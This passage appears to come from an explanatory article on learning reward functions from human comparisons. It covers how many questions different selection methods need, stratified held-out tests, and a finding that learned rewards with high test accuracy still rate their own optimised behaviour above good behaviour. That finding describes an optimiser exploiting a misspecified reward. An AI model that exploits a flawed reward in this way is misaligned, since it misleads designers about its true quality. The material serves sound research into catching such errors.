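Flexibility requires more answers. To predict 90 per cent of choices correctly on a test with many close calls, Park and Collins's program needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by their own method, which scores a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about a set of undecided comparisons. At two minutes per question, even the shortest session would take almost 14 hours. With the largest number of outcomes they tested, information gain needed more questions than random choice, possibly because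 it kept selecting questions about regions where the candidate rewards disagreed only for lack of data.

### Testing on held-out comparisons

Designers can test a learned reward by checking whether it predicts held-out comparisons, but the result depends on which comparisons they choose. Park and Collins divided their test pairs into four groups by the difference in true reward, so that high accuracy on easy pairs would not mask errors on hard ones. Counting only pairs with at least a moderate difference reduced the number of questions their program needed to reach the same accuracy from 413 to about 50. With real users, the true differences are unknown, so designers would have to estimate them, for example from how consistently people answer.

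Even a balanced test can miss the error if its trajectories come from the same source as the training queries. Every network in Tien and colleagues' main experiment passed such a test. In some of their other experiments, models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent.

The error showed up when they maximised the learned reward and compared the resulting behaviour with good behaviour. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the behaviour it produced higher than the good behaviour. Designers can ask a person to make the same comparison. In the speed example, maximising the reward with w = 1 produces a car that drives at 3. That reward gives a 0.88 probability that the driver will prefer this car to one driving at 1. The true probability is 0.02, so one question will usually expose the mistake.

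Each answer used for testing leaves one fewer for training, but designers can ask fewer test questions if they choose the most informative ones and reweight the results. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights for testing because the drawback they found for neural networks arises only in training. The test questions must also cover the scenes in which the system will operate.
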